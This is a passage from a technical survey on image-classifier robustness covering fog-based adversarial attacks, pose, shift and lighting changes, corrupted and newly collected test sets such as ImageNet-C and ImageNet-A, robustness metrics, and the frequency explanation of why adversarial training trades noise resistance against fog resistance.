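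Real haze forms independently of the classifier, whereas FogFool computes a new pattern for each picture. Thick haze hides more of the ground than thin haze, but FogFool keeps 40% of the original contrast everywhere and varies only the brightness of the layer on top. Its gradient steps can also change the red, green and blue values separately. Zhuang and colleagues blended the fog into image files and did not test it in the air or through a camera. The unoptimised fog more closely resembles an unplanned change, although it too is simulated and has the same density in every picture.

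The fogged pictures also transferred between networks. Zhuang and colleagues computed them on three networks and tested them on five others. On average, the pictures fooled those five networks 51.6% of the time in the first collection and 83.7% in the second, while the best of the other attacks reached 50.6% and 76.3%. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fog's smooth, coarse structure, which may affect features that many networks share. But the other attacks did not fade the picture first, so the fading may explain part of the difference.

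Some wrong labels were more common than others. ResNet-50 often labelled fogged pictures "golf course", while DenseNet-201 often used "river". Universal perturbations also produce dominant labels, but FogFool computes a separate pattern for each picture. All the networks mostly labelled chaparral, a type of shrubland, as "forest", probably because the two look alike from above. Repeating the count with unoptimised fog would show which of these tendencies come from the attack and which from the loss of contrast.

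## Controlled changes of pose, position and lighting

FogFool's haze fools networks mainly because a search has shaped it. Experimenters can also leave an object's surface alone and change only its position, orientation or lighting. People often barely notice such a change, but it can be very large by the measures usually applied to pixel attacks.

If a 224 by 224 greyscale picture is filled with black and white vertical stripes, each 8 pixels wide, moving the stripes one pixel to the right turns 28 columns from black to white or white to black. Every pixel in those columns changes by the full 255 steps, about 32 times the usual budget of 8 steps (8/255). The L2 length of the change is √(28 × 224), or about 79, while a perturbation that uses the whole budget at every pixel has a length of 8/255 × 224, or about 7. Slightly dimmer light might lower every value by 10%, which takes about 25 steps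 off each white pixel and also exceeds the budget.

These norms don't measure how many numbers can be set independently to produce a change. A pixel attack on the striped picture can set 50,176 numbers separately. A sideways shift takes one number, and the pose of a solid object takes six, three for position and three for rotation. Moving an object changes many pixels together, so nobody can match each pixel's change to the sign of a network's weight, as the attacker does in the weighted sum. Training pictures also vary in position and brightness, so a network may learn to ignore such changes. If it still fails, the cause is probably different from that of its failures under pixel attacks.

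### Searching over rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues compared the search methods on MNIST and ImageNet as well as CIFAR-10. They again allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees, with shifts of up to 24 pixels on the larger ImageNet pictures. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

| How the rotation and shift are chosen | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3% | 76.0% |
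| One random draw | 94.2% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps | 79.8% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random draws | 73.3% | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 grid points | 26.0% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift fooled the networks more often than 200 gradient steps did. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat areas. Gradient steps climb the nearest peak and stop there. The angles that fool a network on one picture also tend to fall into separate ranges, so the network may misclassify a picture at 5 and 20 degrees but not at 12.

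The failures are concentrated on certain pictures. If each random draw on ImageNet had an independent 63.4% chance of being classified correctly, only about 1% of pictures would be classified correctly on all ten draws, but 47.8% were. Most pictures failed at only a few grid points, while a sizeable minority failed at at least a fifth of them.

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves black areas, which might explain the errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that no part was lost, and trained networks on the padded pictures. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

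Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under the grid search from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked better, reaching 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. On MNIST, adversarial training against pixel perturbations lowered accuracy under the grid search to 1.2%, from 26.0% with ordinary training. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, so the two kinds of change seem to exploit largely separate weaknesses.

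### One-pixel shifts and skipped positions

Much smaller movements can also change a label. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel, without searching for a direction that would cause an error. In one test they cropped a random square from each photograph, as training programs do, then moved the crop by one pixel. This changed the label on 5% to 14% of pictures, depending on the network. In another test they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel, which changed 11% to 29% of labels.

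This is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. If an ear moves one pixel to the right, a filter's response to it should move too, and the sum of the responses over the whole picture should stay the same. But most such networks save computation by keeping the responses at only some positions, such as every second one. A filter that responds only when centred exactly on the ear may miss it if the ear's centre falls on a skipped position.

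The standard remedy from signal processing is to blur before skipping. Azulay and Weiss use a row of seven numbers to show why blurring is not enough in a neural network. The row contains one feature, and the right-hand column shows it moved one place to the left.

| Step | Original position | Moved one place |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the feature | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
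| Keep every second number | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
| Set numbers below 5 to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 6, 0, 0 (sum 6) |

Blurring makes the two sums equal after the skipping, but the next step, a threshold like those in real networks, makes them differ again. In Inception-ResNet-v2, the skipping over all layers adds up to a factor of 60 in each direction, so the design guarantees an unchanged response for only one shift in 3,600. This fits what Azulay and Weiss found when they read labels from different layers. One-pixel shifts changed fewer than 5% of labels read from an early layer, and more of those read from deeper ones. They also trained a small CIFAR-10 network that skips no positions. Its labels did not depend on position at all, even for shrunken pictures of a kind absent from its training data, and its accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network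 with skipping. On larger pictures, a network without skipping needs too much computation to be practical.

Some pictures are much more sensitive than others, which skipping does not explain. Photographers tend to place the subject in the middle and fill the frame with it, and nearly all ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are centred close-ups of the face. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each test picture was by comparing it with its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the labels of the most typical pictures, but changed those of the least typical almost 30% of the time. The networks had apparently learned to ignore shifts only for the kinds of picture they had trained on. Networks with added blurring showed the same pattern, with up to 20% of labels changing for untypical pictures.

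### Familiar objects in unusual poses

Turning a solid object hides some of its parts and reveals others, which rotating a picture of it cannot do. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) studied this with 30 detailed computer models of objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, each from a different ImageNet class. They rendered each object from different sides against a plain background. Inception v3 labelled 83.2% of ordinary views correctly, slightly more than it achieves on real ImageNet photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious obstacle.

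They then drew the object's position and all three rotation angles at random. For the median object, Inception v3 gave the correct label in only 3.1% of poses. This figure covers a mathematical range of poses rather than the views a camera normally records, so the object could be upside down or very distant. Correct answers clustered at short distances, so some of the failures probably involve objects too small to identify.

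Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the network classified correctly and varied one quantity at a time. The smallest changes that caused an error were typically rotations of 8 to 10 degrees, a sideways movement of two pixels, or a 5.4% change in apparent size. Correct answers were rare, so many of these starting poses probably lay near the edge of a small region of poses that the network classified correctly. The usual front view may be more stable.

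Accuracy differed little between bright, medium and dark lighting. For the median object, the largest gap between any two settings was 2.3 percentage points. But accuracy was near 3% and could hardly fall further, so this is weak evidence that lighting is harmless.

Real objects are easier to recognise than these random poses, but they show a similar effect. For *Catastrophic Child's Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues flew a drone around 460 objects from 23 ImageNet classes. The drone stopped at eight positions around each object and took 30 pictures at each stop. These pictures differed slightly because the drone could not hover perfectly still. The tests used only pairs of pictures that paid volunteers had judged to show the same object. The table gives the average accuracy of AlexNet, ResNet-34 and VGG16.

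| Training pictures | Choice of test picture | Front view, camera shake | Turned view |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Random | 73.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet | Worst of five | 51.3% | 33.0% |
| Drone pictures, front views only | Random | 82.0% | 63.7% |
| Drone pictures, all views | Random | 87.1% | 79.1% |

Turning the object lowered accuracy by 26.5 points for the networks trained on ImageNet. Picking the worst of five nearly identical front views lowered it almost as much, even though the drone had moved only slightly between them. Three kinds of adversarial training on pixel perturbations left accuracy on the turned views almost unchanged, at 47.5% on average. When the networks also trained on drone pictures from every side, adversarial training reduced accuracy on those views from 79.1% to 72.3%.

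Both teams added the missing views to the training set. Alcorn and colleagues trained an AlexNet on unusual poses of their 30 objects, which reduced its error rate on random poses of those objects from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, its error rate was still 89.2%. The network had mostly learned what those particular objects look like from every side. In the drone experiment, Ho and colleagues also tested on new objects, yet adding the side views raised accuracy on turned views by 15 points. This is probably because they trained on 16 objects per class, while Alcorn and colleagues used one. The larger drone set also contained more pictures, which may account for part of the gain.

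### Errors inside the range of the training pictures

If missing views fully explained these errors, a network trained on every kind of view should not make them. Madan, Pfister and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021) by rendering about half a million training pictures of objects in 11 categories. They drew the camera's position, direction, tilt and field of view at random from fixed ranges, along with the number of lights (one to four) and their positions, sizes and colours. All the objects had the same plain material and background. Every view was equally likely, so no pose was unusual for these networks.

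Their search over camera settings runs as follows.

1. Render a new picture from the same ranges and check that the network labels it correctly.
2. Draw several slightly different camera settings around the original ones.
3. Render and classify the picture for each, and stop if any of them gets a wrong label.
4. Otherwise, move the centre of the search towards the settings that gave the correct class the lowest probability, and adjust how far it spreads in each direction.
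5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds.

The search over lighting works the same way. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures for which the search found an error, and the average change it needed as a percentage of the allowed range.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% (change of 1.8%) | 42% (6.5%) |
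| Network with blurring before skipping | 82% | 45% (2.3%) | 40% (7.0%) |
| Network built to ignore shifts | 80% | 53% (2.2%) | 25% (6.7%) |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% (1.3%) | 65% (4.6%) |

These results suggest that such errors also arise on familiar kinds of input. The search stayed within the ranges used to generate the training pictures, and it usually found an error close to a picture that the network had labelled correctly. Madan and colleagues also plotted the errors on randomly drawn pictures and found no clusters at any camera position or angle.

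But an input can lie inside the range and still be far from every training picture. Madan and colleagues made 1,000 pictures of each object, but the camera alone has ten settings, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take 1,024 pictures. Even the best network also mislabelled 18% of ordinary test pictures. When errors are that common, a search among nearby views will often find one, and the least accurate network was also the easiest to fool.

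A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues avoids the problem of low accuracy. Networks had to tell apart points whose coordinates all lay between −10 and 10 from points whose coordinates all lay between 20 and 40. They classified over 99% of new points correctly, yet the search found an error near almost every point unless the training set was very large. With 100 coordinates instead of 20, the networks needed almost 100 times as many training points to become robust. With 500 coordinates, ten million points were not enough. Madan and colleagues conclude that errors lie near the true boundary between classes, where random training points almost never fall. Their plots support this explanation for the artificial points. It is plausible but unproven for pictures of objects, because they could not make the same plots without an exact definition of where a chair turns into a table, which nobody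 has.

### Telling the causes apart

Missing views, skipped positions and reliance on background or texture can all produce the same wrong label, so experimenters have to remove one possible cause at a time. Adding side views helped in the drone experiment, which suggests that missing views caused some of the errors. A CIFAR-10 network became completely insensitive to shifts once it no longer skipped positions, but the network built to ignore shifts still failed when Madan and colleagues moved the camera in three dimensions. Skipped positions can therefore explain sudden changes in a network's output after a one-pixel shift, but not most of the errors on turned objects.

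Background is easier to rule out as a cause of the errors. Networks can sometimes name an object from its surroundings alone, so they might fail to recognize a boat on a road. Alcorn and colleagues used one plain background for every pose, and Madan and colleagues used one for all their training and test pictures, so the surroundings cannot explain the errors in either study. Madan and colleagues also gave every object the same material, which rules out misleading surface texture.

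Local details may still mislead a network when textures are natural. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, report that networks ranked "matchstick" above "stretcher" for a rotated stretcher, perhaps because its thin legs resemble matches. They base this interpretation on individual pictures and suggest testing it by varying texture and shape separately.

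### Newer models

Recent networks are steadier under small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut a 224-pixel window from a slightly larger photograph and moved it by one pixel. This removes one row or column of pixels from the picture and adds a new one, as happens when a camera turns slightly. They tested DINOv2, trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned pictures. For each shift, they checked the label and which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class was closest in the network's representation.

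| Network | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Most similar picture changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |

DINOv2 changed its label about half as often as ResNet-50. OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet-50, but Shifman and Weiss assigned its labels by a different method, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The last column shows that a model's representation can be unstable even when its label is stable. The measure in that column is very sensitive, though, because a tiny change can alter the result when two pictures are almost equally similar.

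Shifman and Weiss also found a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the network. Two pictures that differ by a one-pixel shift share nearly all their crops, so the same crop usually scores highest in both. This reduced the rate at which DINOv2's label changed under the worst one-pixel shift to 1.3%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

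Models differ more on larger rotations. Ollikka and colleagues rendered 51 objects upright and in unusual poses, and asked each model to choose between the correct name and one wrong name, so guessing would score 50%. Five image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects but 67.1% on rotated ones. Among models that take both pictures and text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% on the rotated objects and GPT-4o scored 84.8%. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, about the same as people with unlimited time. Newer versions have since replaced these models, but the Gemini result shows that by 2024 at least one model could reliably recognize objects in unusual poses. Nobody outside Google knows whether its design or its training data made the difference.

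Most tests from 2025 and 2026 go beyond naming an object, and models still struggle in them when the viewpoint changes. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models mark out each object in a picture taken from a new viewpoint. CLIP and three generations of DINO held up best, while SigLIP2, a newer model of CLIP's kind, degraded substantially at extreme angles. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models used pictures of a task to judge how far it had advanced. Most did substantially worse when the pictures came from different viewpoints, and small and medium-sized models declined the most.

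Models that control robots from camera pictures are especially sensitive to changes in the camera. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites a benchmark on which such changes reduced success rates from over 90% to below 30%. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a method that raised one model's average success at unseen camera angles from 28.4% to 38.4%, which is still low. A robot may identify the lamp correctly and still reach for the wrong place, because the same arm movement looks different from another angle.

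*Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested five models that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions from several photographs. Rotating the photographs made the reconstructions worse, and the models' confidence did not reliably indicate the errors. Phones often store a picture sideways with a tag that viewing software uses to turn it upright. Four of the five models received such pictures sideways because their official image-loading programs ignore the tag.

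These recent tests all changed the viewpoint or the picture's orientation, not the lighting. The search by Madan and colleagues is therefore still the most informative lighting experiment here, but it used small networks, so it is unclear whether current models have the same weakness.

### Transfer, wrong labels and random sampling

One network can share nearly all of another's errors on unusual poses because it fails on nearly every random pose. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. For the median object, AlexNet also mislabelled 99.9% of these poses, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. But AlexNet mislabelled 99.7% of random poses of the same objects, so knowing that Inception v3 had failed on a pose added almost no information about whether AlexNet would fail on it.

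A better test compares poses that the source model mislabelled with poses it recognised. Ollikka and colleagues sorted their rotated pictures this way, using a network called EfficientNet. The five other classifiers were right on 80.0% of the pictures that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% of those it had mislabelled. So the errors do transfer, although some of the difference may arise because the mislabelled pictures were harder. Nobody added a pattern to these pictures, so shared training data is a more natural explanation than a signal hidden in the pixels. Azulay and Weiss likewise found that three networks trained on the same photographs became sensitive to shifts in the same kinds of untypical picture.

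Transfer is far from universal. Ho and colleagues searched for the views that fooled the most of their 81 classifiers, and the most successful one they show, of a bowl, fooled 36. Many of the 81 shared a design or training pictures, so such a view might have fooled an even smaller share of a more varied group.

The wrong label is harder to predict than in a targeted pixel attack. When Inception v3 and a second network both misclassified a pose, AlexNet agreed with Inception v3 on the label 10.1% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 27.7% of the time. Random guessing among the 999 wrong labels would match 0.1% of the time. As with pixel attacks, the fair baseline is higher, since different networks may give the same few labels to a fire engine seen from below. Inception v3 still gave the median object 240 different wrong labels with high confidence, so no single label dominated as "brain coral"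 does under a universal perturbation.

Someone who controls the pose can steer the label to some extent. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues chose the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often and searched for poses that would produce them. Random search produced the chosen label in 78% of cases, and a search that estimated gradients from small movements did so in 92%. Gradients helped here, unlike in the experiments with rotated pictures, probably because each search began from the best of 300 random poses. The targets were also labels the object was already known to produce. A pixel attack can usually reach any label on its source model because it can add whatever pattern that label requires, while a pose search is limited to the object's own shape and colours.

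Errors from rotations and shifts differ most from adversarial errors in how easily random sampling finds them. Random noise within a per-pixel limit rarely changes a label, but one random rotation and shift lowered ImageNet accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. An ordinary user can therefore run into rotation and shift errors without an attacker.

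## Corrupted and newly collected photographs

A random rotation and shift needs no attacker, but the experimenter still decides how far to turn the picture. Collections of corrupted or newly taken photographs are closer to the images a classifier receives in ordinary use. Nobody optimises these pictures against a model, although one well-known collection consists of photographs selected because a model got them wrong.

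### Four test sets built around ImageNet

| Test set | How its makers obtained the pictures | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Applied simulated corruptions to existing ImageNet pictures | Type and strength of corruption |
| ImageNetV2 | Collected new photographs by repeating ImageNet's original method | As little difference from ImageNet as possible |
| ObjectNet | Asked many people to photograph everyday objects | Background, rotation and viewpoint |
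| ImageNet-A | Downloaded photographs and kept those that a ResNet-50 got wrong | The model's failure |

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C with 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Because every corrupted picture has a clean original, any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption. But the choice of corruptions is narrow. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no hidden objects, shifts or rotations.

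Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved all the published files as lightly compressed JPEGs, which added an extra corruption. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an Inception v3 that they had trained on noisy pictures. It classified 57% of pictures correctly when they added the strongest Gaussian noise themselves, but only 10% of the published files with the same noise. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

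It is harder to say what caused an error on newly taken photographs. A model could do worse on ImageNetV2 because of the framing, the lighting, the choice of objects or several small differences together. ObjectNet narrows the possibilities. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the dataset's makers controlled the background, rotation and viewpoint of crowd-sourced photographs, so a model gets less help from an object's usual surroundings. The overall score still doesn't separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint.

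*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built ImageNet-A from a large number of photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. It removed every photograph that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, as well as those for which the model gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. The final dataset has 7,500 photographs from 200 classes. This method alters no pixels, but it is still a search for failures, over existing photographs instead of perturbations.

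We can therefore use a low score on ImageNet-A as evidence that models share errors, but not as a measure of how often a model fails on ordinary photographs. If two networks made errors independently, and the second classified 70% of the downloaded photographs correctly, it would also be right on about 70% of those the first got wrong. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the score expected from guessing. Their errors overlapped almost completely with ResNet-50's. Similar training probably explains part of this overlap, as it does with unusual poses, but the filter also selected difficult photographs.

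Models more accurate than ResNet-50 gained at least eight percentage points on ImageNet-A for every point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering doesn't necessarily make a test that stays hard.

### Scores that depend on ordinary accuracy

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model *f* on corruption *c* at strength *s*, the corruption error is

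$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} .$$

A model's score is its mean over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. In 2019, ResNet-50 scored 76.7, so it made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures. But on clean pictures it made 45% fewer, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%.

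Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error rate from 44% to 84% and a newer network's from 24% to 64%. The newer network has a corruption error of 64/84, or 76%, even though both error rates rose by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compared the increases in error, and by that measure found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

Taori and colleagues dealt with this problem on a larger scale. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, using 78 models without any special robustness training to work out what accuracy to expect on each new test set. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is a model's accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new one and β the fitted curve, the model's effective robustness is

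$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

For example, suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both test sets. But if the curve predicts 70% for the first and 80% for the second, their effective robustness is +5 and −4 points, so only the first does better than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

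A model can also gain effective robustness by losing accuracy on ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method raises or lowers accuracy on the new test set.

### Resistance to pixel attacks across many models

For models without special training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well. The relationship was about the same for most of the 86 models that used a robustness method, including adversarial training.

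Among models outside the baseline, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to pixel attacks. Resistance to pixel attacks was therefore almost useless for predicting whether a model would do unusually well on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues got similar results for their other collections when they averaged over many corruptions or attacks. Some single corruptions, such as blur and brightness, were better predictors, but training on them did not give models substantial effective robustness on newly collected photographs.

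Extra training data helped more, though not reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points higher on ImageNetV2 than expected, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures scored 0.2 points lower than expected. The gains were small even for the largest datasets. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

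Adversarial training did noticeably affect results on video. Taori and colleagues took short runs of nearly identical frames and scored each model on its worst frame in each run. Adversarially trained models did 6.7 points better than expected on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But these models start from lower accuracy, and on the worst frames they were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ResNet-50s.

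Adversarial training helped more clearly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model did 22.7 points better than expected and 5.7 better than the same kind of network without that training. Pixel robustness can therefore help with some unplanned changes, but the results do not support using it as a general substitute for testing models on such changes, at least for these models, all of which predate CLIP.

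### Better in noise, worse in fog

Averages over many corruptions hide large effects in opposite directions. Ford and colleagues compared three networks of similar design on CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture version of ImageNet-C. One was trained normally, one was trained adversarially at 8/255, and one was trained on pictures with Gaussian noise. Each figure is the average accuracy over five corruption strengths.

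| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

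In Ford and colleagues' detailed results, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest change in contrast. This is the figure most often quoted for this side effect, but it is sometimes wrongly given for fog. In the strongest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%, a slightly larger loss, so the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

Fog causes only part of the loss, since the adversarially trained network is already about nine points less accurate on clean pictures. The gap is eight points in the mildest fog and 32 points in the strongest, so adversarial training makes the network more sensitive to heavy fog.

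Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the score is calculated. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran nearly the same comparison, and adversarial training again raised average accuracy, from 77% to 81%. But when they divided its errors by those of the ordinary network, as in the corruption error, it did worse, scoring 108 against the ordinary network's 100. For brightness, its error rate was 13.0%, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary network. This difference counts as only about eight points in an average of accuracies, but as a 2.6-fold increase when errors are divided.

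### The frequency explanation

Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, like the shading of a sky, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like fine stripes. A natural photograph consists mostly of low frequencies. Fog and low contrast mainly change these, and blur removes high frequencies. Random noise changes all frequencies equally, so high frequencies make up a much larger share of the noise than of the photograph.

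Yin and colleagues propose that adversarial training and training with added noise both make a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. The network then handles corruptions that damage fine detail better, and those that change the broad pattern of light and dark worse.

They first tested this by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, always with the same L2 length. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two resisted high-frequency waves much better but were more sensitive to the lowest frequencies.

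In another experiment, they put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from its input. If the explanation is right, this should have the same kind of side effects as adversarial training, even without any adversarial pictures. As predicted, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% under frosted-glass blur and fell from 90.0% to 81.9% in fog.

High frequencies contain information that helps ordinary networks classify pictures. Yin and colleagues removed nearly everything except the high frequencies from ImageNet pictures, and a network trained and tested on the filtered pictures still classified more than half of them correctly, although people can barely see anything in them. These high-frequency patterns may be among the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

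The explanation works less well for low-frequency corruptions such as fog. It suggests that training on low-frequency noise should protect against fog, but when Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency, its accuracy fell at every level of test fog. At the strongest level, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much accuracy, but not low ones, because most of the content of natural photographs is in the low frequencies. Another possible reason is that matching the strength of each wave doesn't reproduce how the waves combine. Fog forms a connected veil that lowers contrast, whereas their noise is a random pattern added to the image.

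Adversarial perturbations can use low frequencies as well as high ones. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network were spread roughly evenly over all frequencies, while those computed on the adversarially trained network were concentrated in low frequencies, much like natural pictures. Removing fine detail from the input is therefore not a reliable defence, because an attacker can search the remaining frequencies.

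A wave can cause errors even without such a search. Adding certain single waves with an L2 length of 24 reduced ImageNet accuracy to less than 10%, though people could still recognise the objects. The pixel change is computed, but the attacker has to choose little more than the wave's frequency.

Networks also differ in which frequencies they are sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured this directly in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* by splitting the input gradient into frequencies. They found that the sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so the pattern on CIFAR-10 may not hold elsewhere.

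Training can avoid the trade-off between noise and fog. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on pictures transformed in various ways. They removed its brightness and contrast changes, since those also occur in the test. The network still averaged 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and reached 95% in fog, compared with 77% and 90% after ordinary training.

In the 2019 *Distill* discussion, critics of Ilyas and colleagues used the frequency results to argue that adversarial examples are one case of a wider problem, which is that networks use whatever superficial patterns predict the label and fail when those patterns change, with or without an attacker. The critics wanted researchers to work less on small pixel perturbations and more on other changes.

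Ilyas and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that useful high-frequency patterns fit their own claim that networks use features people can't interpret, and that small perturbations are a tiny part of what models should withstand. They added that researchers had mostly treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear in better models, rather than as a result of learning useful features. The two sides disagree more about what to study next than about the evidence. The frequency results don't show that fog and pixel attacks exploit the same features, and the opposite effects of adversarial training suggest that they often don't.

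### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The link is more exact for random noise. Ford and colleagues argue that, given how often a network fails in Gaussian noise, we should expect to find adversarial examples close to the original image.

Suppose the boundary between the correct label and a wrong one is flat and lies at distance *d* from a picture. We add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. This moves the picture in all directions at once, but only movement straight towards the boundary can take it across. That movement has standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and

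$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a picture with *n* values, typical noise has a length of about σ√*n*. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, which gives a length of about 39, roughly 167 times the distance to the nearest error. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by less than a sixth of one of its 255 steps.

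As in the weighted sum, random noise wastes nearly all its length on directions that don't matter to the boundary.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each picture, they found the amount of noise that made the network wrong 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors somewhat farther away than a flat boundary would imply.

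An ImageNet picture of a panda shows both the success and the limits of the formula. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error with a different label only 0.024 away. If a flat boundary were that close, the network would mislabel about 38% of noisy copies. An estimate based on the rate for one label can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

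For pictures that are already noisy, the result holds whatever the shape of the boundary. If the error rate $\mu$ is below 50%, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality at least half of the noisy copies of a picture lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as this bound allows. At 1% errors and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error for any classifier.

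The link also explains some training results. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved errors farther from the original images and made the network more accurate in Gaussian noise, while training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attacks. Several published defences that later turned out not to work had also failed to improve accuracy in noise.

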